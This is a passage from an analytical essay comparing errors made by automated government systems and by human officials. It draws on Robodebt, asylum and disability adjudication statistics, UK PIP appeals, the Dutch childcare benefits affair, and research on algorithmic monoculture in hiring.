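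The report instead found the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the A$5,850 bill is accurate too, because DHS has only an annual total and no reply from the person. In about 20 per cent of cases, DHS raised no debt after the person made contact. Critics had called this the scheme's error rate, but Glenn defended the scheme by noting that the old manual process had produced a similar share. He was right that an explained discrepancy is not in itself a mistake, but the figure covers people who answered, while many of the averaged debts belonged to people who had not. DHS accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, which covered matters such as letters, staff training and help for vulnerable people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. Ministers then cited Glenn's report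 as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Meanwhile, anyone with a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a review, and the tribunal was reaching the opposite conclusion in individual cases. Between 2016 and 2022, its first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as a basis for a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, according to Kyrou. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing, but it sent only written submissions, which did not address whether averaging was lawful.

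The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, but it didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It never appealed any of the other rulings. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas an appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal, because doing so would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". DHS corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. Tribunal members did disagree, with about one decision in five going the department's way, but an appeal was the ordinary way to resolve that disagreement. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission as saying that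 DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

Individual appeals could hardly have limited the harm. Even if each of the 431 decisions had concerned a different person, they would have covered about one in 900 of the people who eventually got refunds. To win, a person had to suspect an error that the debt notice didn't explain and be confident enough to challenge it.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. When the Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again that year, DHS persuaded it to leave the subject out of its next report.

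Court challenges finally worked because the department could not keep the answer private. In 2019, Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato asked the Federal Court to review their debts. Government lawyers warned DHS in March that it had no legal basis for treating Masterton's average income as her actual income. DHS could defend averaging in court, or it could recalculate her debt from other evidence, bring it to zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September, he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady over exactly the period the employer had declared. The government settled Amato's case in November, and the court declared that the averaged data could not prove her debt. On 19 November, the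 government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

That was more than three years after the full rollout and almost five years after the first legal advice. Only part of this time counts as detection delay in the sense used earlier, because people inside both departments knew of the problem from the start. The lawyers who had identified it could not stop the scheme. According to Kyrou, the head of the department responsible for considering tribunal decisions never heard about the adverse ones. Several officials who could have told their superiors about the problem chose not to. Holmes wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that the failure of the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies to hinder the scheme was as disheartening as the dishonesty she had found.

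### What the published totals count

Published figures for the size of Robodebt range from under 100,000 to more than 800,000. Most are compatible because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments that DHS first planned to review |
| 126,571 | People who received debt notices under the online system in 2016 |
| 99,404 | People with averaged debts by 27 January 2017 |
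| 470,000 | Debts that the government said in May 2020 it would refund |
| About 381,000 | People who received refunds |
| A$746 million | Money refunded to them |
| A$1.751 billion | Total value of the debts the government cancelled |
| A$1.872 billion | Value of the class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2021 |

There are more debts than people because one person could have several. The 381,000 figure excludes anyone who received a false debt but never paid any of it, so the rule reached more people than that.

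The A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts probably includes debts that people had already paid, so adding the refunds to reach about A$2.5 billion would count those debts twice. The court's total was less than A$1.9 billion, covering refunds, the cancellation of all unpaid debts, and A$112 million in compensation. Adding the compensation to the A$1.751 billion gives A$1.863 billion, within A$10 million of the court's total. If the A$1.751 billion does include the refunded debts, about A$1 billion of it was money that DHS had demanded but never collected. Most of the settlement returned money the government had no right to or gave up claims it could not enforce.

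The scheme saved almost no money. In September 2019, the government put the scheme's costs at A$606 million and its recoveries at A$785 million. The government later refunded nearly as much as it had recovered.

### The aftermath to 2026

According to Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, the Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and in November 2023 the government accepted 56 of them in full or in principle. The Commission's list has 56 numbered recommendations and a final unnumbered one, which was to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that shields Cabinet documents.

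The clearest reform was the replacement of the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Kyrou, who was describing reforms to his own institution, expected that a tribunal with these powers would have taken on Robodebt by March 2017. He conceded that the department could still have avoided a ruling by the panel. DHS had tried to end Masterton's case without a ruling by reducing her debt to zero.

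Services Australia had also used a second doubtful rule, "income apportionment", a separate method of allocating earnings, until the law changed in December 2020. In February 2023, the agency and DSS told the Ombudsman about the problem. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) examined how the two bodies had responded to the question of whether the method was lawful.

Evidence from the Royal Commission also led the class action's lawyers to challenge the 2021 settlement. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval. This was more than four times the compensation in the first settlement.

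Holding individuals to account took longer. In a sealed chapter, the Commission referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption body first declined to investigate, then reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how it had been made. In March 2026, it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

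The two inquiries disagree on some of this. For example, the Royal Commission had also found that the DSS official Catherine Halbert knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or was intended to. The anti-corruption body applied a statutory definition of corruption, so clearing someone did not mean it found that the person had acted well. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The government released the sealed chapter that week, and the attorney-general told parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was finished, Canberra Daily reported.

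The promised law on automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when a program is making decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. Both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" acting, so it could accept them without committing to pass a law. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024, but its status in late 2026 is uncertain.

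## Estimating what officials get wrong and what others catch

Judging a program fairly requires knowing how often the officials it would replace are wrong and how many of their mistakes others correct. Both are hard to measure because counting errors requires knowing the right answer in every case. Researchers usually measure disagreement instead, by comparing how far apart different officials' decisions are in similar cases.

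### Comparable cases, different answers

The cleanest design is to give identical files to people who work separately. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). At an insurance company, underwriters priced the same hypothetical customers, and claims adjusters valued the same claims. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent of their average price. The typical difference was 55 per cent, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. For adjusters it was 43 per cent. Because the files were identical, differences in caseload explain none of this. But the staff worked alone on an exercise, so the audit measured their first judgments, before any colleague could question them.

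Real cases are never identical, but US immigration courts come close to a natural experiment because each court assigns asylum cases to judges to even out workloads, without regard to the merits. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made between 2000 and 2004. Their closest comparison was between judges in the same court who had each decided at least 50 cases from the same nationality. One Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombians and another in the same building to 88 per cent. For Albanians in New York, grant rates ranged from 5 to 96 per cent.

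Chance explains little of this variation between judges. Los Angeles judges granted asylum to 36 per cent of Chinese applicants on average. If every judge there had the same underlying grant rate, about 95 per cent of those with 117 cases would have granted between 27 and 45 per cent of them. But one judge with 117 cases granted 9 per cent, and another with 118 granted 81 per cent. The judges' workloads also made little difference.

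The mix of cases could explain somewhat more, because court administrators sometimes assign cases by hand and a reopened case usually goes back to the judge who had it before. The comparison between cities is weaker still. Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of the time in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando, but the applicants in the two cities may differ. Applicants with a lawyer won nearly three times as often as those without, perhaps partly because lawyers pick strong cases.

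Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues warn that an outlying judge may be the one who decides fairly. Even so, the gap between two judges sets a floor under their combined error. Suppose the same share of each Miami judge's Colombian cases deserved asylum. If that share was 40 per cent, the judge who granted 5 per cent wrongly refused at least 35 in every 100, and the judge who granted 88 per cent wrongly accepted at least 48. Any other share between 5 and 88 gives the same total of 83, and a share outside that range gives a larger one. So:

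average error rate of two deciders ≥ half the gap between their grant rates

For these two judges the floor is 41.5 per cent. The formula assumes that every case has one right answer. Where the law leaves judges a real choice, part of the gap is legitimate discretion, though an applicant might reasonably object that the outcome depends on which judge is assigned.

American disability judges, who hear appeals from people refused benefits by the Social Security Administration (SSA), vary less, but still a great deal. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers about 3.3 million of their decisions from 2007 to 2015. The judge at the 95th percentile for allowing benefits did so 55 percentage points more often than the judge at the 5th. The gap was still 46 points after GAO adjusted for the claimant's age, impairment and work history, the hearing office,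 the local economy and other factors. With those adjustments, a typical claim had an 88 per cent chance of being allowed by the more generous judge and a 42 per cent chance with the stricter one.

Measured differences between cases therefore account for about 9 of the 55 points. GAO had no measure of how severe each claimant's impairment was, which could matter a lot. But SSA generally assigns cases to judges at random, so severe cases should be spread fairly evenly among them.

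Half of 46 is 23, so that pair of judges must get at least 23 per cent of claims wrong on average. The pair was chosen because it is extreme. If judges' rates follow a bell curve, they are on average about 11 points from the middle rate, so at least about 11 per cent of typical claims get a wrong answer. This rough figure is for hard cases that somebody had already refused once, and it does not apply to an office that checks addresses and payslips.

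According to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a software vendor's compilation of SSA files, approval rates in the year to July 2026 still ranged from 8.6 to 98.2 per cent among 1,000 disability judges with at least 50 decisions. About half of the judges fell between 50 and 70 per cent. These figures are unadjusted, and with only 50 decisions, chance alone can move a judge's rate by 14 points either way. In September 2025, the SSA Office of the Inspector General re-examined the reasons for the differences in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates*, after Congress encouraged an update of a 2017 review.

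TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses government data, gives judges' asylum records over the six years to August 2025 in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In San Francisco, the strictest judge granted 4.8 per cent of cases and the most generous 97.1 per cent. In New York, the range was 2.6 to 92.4 per cent. TRAC did not hold nationality constant, so these comparisons are less controlled than the Miami one.

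### Second signatures and quality samples

Defenders of human offices can accept all of this and reply that the first official's decision is rarely final. The strength of that reply depends on who reviews the case next and what they examine.

A second-signature rule requires another official to approve a decision before it goes out. Suppose caseworkers err in 10 per cent of cases. A supervisor who reads each file and catches four in five errors cuts that to 2 per cent. One who reads only the caseworker's summary and catches one in five cuts it to 8 per cent. Both supervisors sign every form, so an agency can't tell them apart by counting signatures.

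The asylum offices, where officers hear many applicants before any judge does, had supervisory review, training and quality checks. In one region, no officer's grant rate for Ethiopians differed from the office average of 72 per cent by more than half of that average. In another, officers' grant rates for Indians ranged from 3 to 88 per cent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought that training and review could well explain the consistency of the better offices, but the same safeguards evidently didn't produce consistency everywhere. Supervision may also make decisions consistent by leading every officer to make the same mistake.

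Quality sampling means rechecking a selection of decisions, usually after they have gone out. An agency that samples 1 per cent of cases at random can correct only about 1 per cent of its errors directly. The sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, including errors that nobody would complain about. Until 2011, SSA had no random review of allowed claims, so it had little chance of finding out how often judges awarded benefits to people who didn't qualify.

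By 2016, the Social Security Administration (SSA) ran five kinds of quality review of judges' decisions and spent at least $11 million a year on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that several had similar goals and might review similar claims, and that SSA had never systematically evaluated whether they worked. SSA cut back two of the five that year to move staff to its backlog. Between 2007 and 2015, the adjusted gap between strict and generous judges narrowed from 50 to 45 percentage points. Officials credited this partly to the reviews and partly to scrutiny after a fraud scandal, but GAO could not determine whether the narrowing was statistically significant.

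### Following 3.6 million decisions to the tribunal

Unlike sampling, reconsideration and appeal begin with a request from the person affected. Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability, has unusually good figures on both. A health professional assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then decides the claim. A claimant who disagrees must ask DWP to look again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before appealing to an independent tribunal.

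DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025, and any challenges to them up to March 2026. It separates first decisions on a claim from later reviews of an existing award.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested | 710,000 (20%) | 300,000 (12%) |
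| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals where DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Of 710,000 reconsiderations of initial decisions, 16 per cent, or about 114,000, changed the award. About 241,000 claimants went on to appeal, and DWP conceded 19 per cent of those appeals, or 46,000. Tribunals overturned 3 per cent of the 3.6 million initial decisions, or 108,000. Together these come to 268,000, about 7 per cent of all initial decisions.

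This total is approximate. It counts a claimant twice if DWP raised her award on reconsideration and the tribunal raised it again. The percentages leave out withdrawn reconsiderations, which makes the total slightly too high. Some recent claimants had not finished appealing, which makes it too low. Rounding in the 3 per cent figure could shift the total by 18,000 either way.

Reconsideration accounts for 114,000 of the 268,000 corrections, or 43 per cent. In most of the other 154,000 cases, a DWP official had already reviewed the claim, using much the same papers as for the first decision, and left the claimant with an award that DWP or the tribunal later raised.

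New evidence seems to help more than a second reading. In 2019, DWP began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to ask for further evidence during reconsideration. The share of all PIP reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. This doesn't prove that contacting claimants caused the rise, but it fits the repaid-loan example, in which the caseworker got the right answer by writing to the claimant.

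### Why winning most appeals proves little

Claimants won 65 per cent of PIP tribunal hearings, but only a small minority of decisions ever reach a hearing. The rate therefore doesn't show that most PIP decisions are wrong, as critics claim, or that the tribunal catches the mistakes, as defenders claim.

In award reviews, the tribunal sided with claimants more often, in 80 per cent of hearings, but the whole process corrected a smaller share of decisions. The same calculation gives about 160,000 corrections, or 6 per cent of decisions.

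To know what fraction of errors the system catches, one would have to know how many errors remain among the 3.3 million initial decisions that nobody changed. Counting each of the 268,000 corrections as one caught error, the answer could be almost anything:

| If this share of unchanged decisions is wrong | Errors nobody caught | Share of all errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 67,000 | 80% |
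| 5% | 167,000 | 62% |
| 10% | 333,000 | 45% |
| 20% | 666,000 | 29% |

Appeal figures can't show which row is right, because people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, more help or more stamina than people who don't. The error rate among the rest is therefore probably well below 65 per cent, but it is unlikely to be zero. About 596,000 of the reconsiderations left the award unchanged and 241,000 appeals followed, so roughly 355,000 claimants did not appeal. If tribunals would have sided with even a fifth of them, another 71,000 errors went uncaught.

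A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first official made a mistake. The tribunal may have heard the claimant in person or seen a medical letter that didn't exist before. In the American system, a claimant can also become eligible just by getting older during the wait. SSA's rules become easier to satisfy at 50, 55 and 60, and in its plan for 2018 the agency assumed a 600-day wait for a hearing decision. A claimant refused at 53 and a half could be 55 by the time a judge decides.

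Appeals also miss awards that are too high, just as complaints missed the people Robodebt billed too little. Only a sample or a later review can find those errors.

### When officials err together

In the earlier calculation, an office of 100 caseworkers had a steadier total of errors than a program because the caseworkers' error rates were independent. The record of disability judges suggests that independence can't be assumed. Their average allowance rate fell from 70 per cent in 2008 to 55 per cent in 2015, according to GAO, while the unadjusted gap between strict and generous judges stayed near 55 points. The judges became stricter as a group even though they disagreed with one another as much as before. If 70 per cent was the right rate, they were wrongly refusing many more people by 2015, and if 55 per cent was right, they had been wrongly paying many people in 2008.

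The share of asylum cases that immigration judges denied had risen to 94 per cent by June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Part of the rise came from replacing judges. Over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38 per cent of the bench at the end of fiscal 2024. Immigration judges lack the job protection of federal judges, and the administration removed some who had high grant rates, according to Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. The New York judges it fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5 per cent of the time on average, according to Schuettler's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (2025).

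The judges who stayed also denied asylum more often. TRAC looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. More than two dozen judges told The New York Times (2026) that they felt consistent pressure to deport people or risk losing their jobs. "All of us are looking over our shoulders," said Holly D'Andrea, a Texas judge appointed in the first Trump administration.

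Fear is only one possible cause. *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on the lawyer's blog The Asylumist, attributes much of the rise in denials to two changes in the rules for people who arrived at the Mexican border. One, from the Biden administration, covers arrivals from May 2023 to May 2025. Grant rates had also been falling for years before the firings. If the law changed and judges applied it correctly, their denials are not errors. These figures can't show which explanation is right, or whether both are. Under either one, hundreds of judges moved in the same direction for shared reasons, so any mistake in the new rules, or caused by the new pressure, would affect most applicants.

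A noise audit of these judges might well show an improvement, because judges who grant only 5.5 per cent of cases overall have little room to differ. If they had equal caseloads, at most 11 per cent of them could be granting half their cases or more. The outcome would depend less on which judge heard the case, but nearly all applicants would lose.

Less dramatic pressures have the same effect. Officials who learn from one manual repeat its mistakes, as the carer's allowance staff did. A savings target can push everyone to skip the same enquiry, as in Robodebt's manual phase. British staff following a uniform process also stopped families' child benefit by hand. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that judges' earlier careers were associated with how often they granted asylum, so an agency that hires mostly from one background is likely to get a narrower range of decisions.

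### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials, judges and a computer model all contributed to the same error. The tax authority offered working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority took back the entire benefit for the year.

A hypothetical mother has childcare costs of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She can document payments of €11,500, leaving €500 undocumented. A proportionate rule would reclaim the same fraction of her benefit, about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes the full €10,000.

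Officials made the rule harsher in practice. From 2013, a fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of helping parents cheat, and officials stopped payments to an agency's customers as a group, often without evidence against individual families. They also classed many parents with large debts as deliberate or grossly negligent, which denied them an ordinary payment plan. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, concluded that the department had acted wrongly in one of these investigations and should compensate the parents, but her managers disregarded her advice.

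Many parents appealed, but the country's highest court for such cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, held for years that the law required full recovery. Lower courts generally followed it. Each parent had a separate hearing before a separate judge, but nearly all got the same answer on the main point. PIP claimants win most hearings because the tribunal weighs the facts afresh. A Dutch parent could persuade the judge of every fact and still lose, because the judge read the statute the same way the official had.

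The tax authority also used a risk-scoring model from 2013 to rank applications, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and how the officials who got the files were not told why the score was high. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, presents the affair as a prime example of a statistical model that pursued recovery of money without regard for due process. That account is persuasive about who came under suspicion, but it explains less about what happened next. The recovery rule was older than the model, people had chosen to enforce it, and the fraud team found many of the families it investigated through their childminding agency rather than a score. Deleting the model in 2014 would have spared some parents an investigation,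 but a parent who came under suspicion for another reason would still have owed the full €10,000.

O'Sullivan puts the number of families wrongly accused of fraud at tens of thousands. When the scandal broke, the most quoted figure was about 26,000 parents. The compensation scheme later received nearly 70,000 applications and had accepted around 40,000 of them by 2025. The number accepted is higher than 26,000 partly because the scheme also covers parents whom the authority treated unjustly without accusing them of fraud.

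Individual appeals did not end it. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws spent years forcing the release of documents. In October 2019, the Council of State reversed its reading of the statute, which had not changed, and held that the authority could recover a proportionate amount. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

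### What an office must show

An office's errors should be treated as scattered only if its officials can reach different answers without risking their jobs and did not all learn the same mistake. The second condition is easy to miss because measuring how often officials agree can't reveal a mistake they all make. A better test is to give the same 50 files to 20 officials working separately, and have a panel from outside the agency decide the right answers from the evidence. The spread among the officials' answers measures their scattered error, and the difference between their average answer and the panel's measures the error they share.

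Any claim that the system catches officials' errors needs its own evidence. People must be told enough to suspect a mistake and have the time to contest it. The reviewer must have evidence that the first official lacked, or at least be willing to read the law differently. Estimating how many errors are missed also requires rechecking a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged, including generous ones. For PIP, carefully rechecking 1,000 unchanged decisions would usually be enough to tell a 2 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, and so to show whether the system catches most of its errors or fewer than half.

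Finally, when a successful appeal exposes a mistake in a manual or in a settled reading of the law, the agency has to correct it for everyone affected, including those who never appealed.

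## Deciding whether uniform error is worse than the same amount of scattered error

If an office and a program are expected to make the same number of mistakes, the case against the program has to rest on some other difference between uniform and scattered error. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly debated this in the context of hiring, where many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors, so some of their conclusions depend on how job markets work.

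### From one bad decision to a closed market

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a hiring manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces does not wrong the applicants she turns away.

Creel and Hellman reach this conclusion by asking what a rejected applicant could complain about. The manager owes him predictability only if she promised it, perhaps by advertising other criteria. He can't complain that she followed no rule, because she did follow one. His remaining complaint is that shoelaces are a poor guide to who will do the job well. For that to wrong him, she would have to owe it to him to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. They agree that rejecting someone for his race wrongs him, but not because it is arbitrary, since a racial criterion can be statistically useful to an employer and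 still be wrong.

Now suppose a screening program learns a meaningless pattern from its training data, and most employers in the sector use that program. An applicant it rejects can no longer simply try the next employer. On many moral theories, losing access to a whole area of life is a serious harm that needs a justification. A meaningless pattern can't justify it. Creel and Hellman add that even an accurate criterion may not justify shutting someone out everywhere.

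Their remedy is to add randomness so that the same people aren't always excluded. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. Each program judges 999 applicants correctly, so an employer loses no accuracy by choosing between the programs at random for each decision. If every employer does this, neither Alice nor Juan is permanently excluded.

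Only part of this argument applies to mass decisions by public bodies. Creel and Hellman limit their claim about isolated decisions to fields without set criteria, and the law sets criteria for a benefits office. The shop assistant whose repaid loan the program counts as income has a legal right to the missing £300, so the mistake wrongs her even if it happens to nobody else. She also has no other agency to apply to. That was true before automation too, but the office then had caseworkers who read the rule differently from one another. The agency also could not defend choosing at random between a correct and an incorrect reading of the law, because it would knowingly underpay some people.

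### How a more accurate algorithm can produce worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen when firms compete for the same candidates. A simplified version of their model shows why.

Two firms each want to hire one person. One candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time and last the other half. A vendor offers an algorithm that ranks her first 70 per cent of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

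| A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| It uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, instead of the 37.5 per cent it would have if both used recruiters. Two recruiters both overlook her a quarter of the time, while the shared ranking misses her 30 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her.

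In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 67 and 75 per cent of the time. Below that range, a firm does better to keep its recruiter when the other firm buys the algorithm. Above it, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than using two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate modest losses, about 4 per cent in one case with three candidates. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with some other kinds of error, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor.

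A public agency usually has no competitor to pick up the people it overlooks. Instead, reviewers and tribunals take a second look at its decisions. The agency would face a version of the same problem if it used one program for both the first decision and the review, even if that program were more accurate than either its caseworkers or its reviewers.

### Measuring whether the same people lose everywhere

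Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of how far failures pile up on the same individuals, which they call outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected to fail everywhere by chance

The expected share is the product of the deciders' separate failure rates. If two employers each reject 30 per cent of applicants, they would both reject the same 9 per cent by chance. If they in fact both reject the same 18 per cent, the measure is 2. If they always agree, they reject the same 30 per cent and the measure is about 3.3. A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as expected by chance.

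Dividing by the chance rate separates the overlap in refusals from how often each decider refuses, but it can make a small problem look large. Two identical programs that each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of people score 50, because only 0.04 per cent would be refused by both if their errors were independent. The programs shut out far fewer people than the two employers who score 3.3, so the measure is hard to interpret without the share of people who are refused everywhere.

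In experiments on standard datasets, the 2022 team found that training systems on the same data reliably raised the measure. Building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then looked for the same pattern among real job seekers. They used records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, then uses it to recommend applicants. On average, the model did not recommend 41.8 per cent of them. The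 researchers counted this as a rejection because positions drew 2,404 applications on average and employers could hardly read them all.

Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, about 3 per cent would have got none. That estimate is rough because rejection rates differed between positions. The researchers' baseline allows for those differences, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation.

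The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers drew positions only from those that similar applicants had tried, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

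These results show that rejections were correlated, but not that they were mistaken. The team had no measure of how good the applicants were, and sound models would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Sarah Bana said in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the team, that the paper contains no causal evidence. Some of the correlation comes from shared data rather than shared rules, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad result affects every application the person makes in that period.

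For comparison, the team re-analysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as chance predicted. But those researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Independent human recruiters would probably agree more often about real applicants, so the experiment can't show how much of the correlation at pymetrics human recruiters would also have produced.

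### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken, although Raghavan helped to prove the 2021 result. They count jobs instead of recommendations, because someone who passes a screening but never hears about it and doesn't get the job has gained very little.

If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one can still be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice.

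A critic could answer that the ten may then all come from one group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can lose under separate algorithms even if no firm ranks them low. A woman gets no job if all 90 firms rank her second and each has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to lose out under either system. The shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and safer if none does.

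They give a similar answer to the fear that the same people will lose year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. Next year the candidates' records change so much that both rankings reverse, but B still has no job. If the firms shared one ranking, the person without a job would change whenever the person ranked last changed.

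Hedden and Raghavan also argue that sharing an algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect, because every outcome can be traced to one ranking. The pymetrics data partly support them. Among applicants who reported their race, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in about 11 per cent of positions, which received 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants. They could find this because they had one vendor's records, but the vendor's own earlier analysis had missed it by pooling all the positions.

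The objection they take most seriously is that a shared algorithm loses information. Separate evaluators together know more than any one of them. They also make different choices, so someone is more likely to give an unfamiliar candidate a chance and find out how good she is. In the paper's simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one of similar quality.

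But a shared algorithm can also combine the separate ones, for example by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined version hired the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The combined version also did well over repeated rounds of hiring. The separate algorithms in these simulations had independent errors, which makes them look better than they would in practice, because real algorithms often share training data.

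Combining separate judgments works in principle, but someone has to make them. Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building the algorithm. Similarly, an agency that dismisses its caseworkers cannot average in their views, because they no longer read the files.

Competition may limit the loss where firms can choose. In one model that Hedden and Raghavan cite, the best possible result is never more than twice as good as what firms get by acting in their own interest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives a bound for a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it. A firm gains by finding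 good people its rivals overlook, but a benefits agency has no similar incentive to find eligible claimants its program refuses.

### When nobody else gets the place

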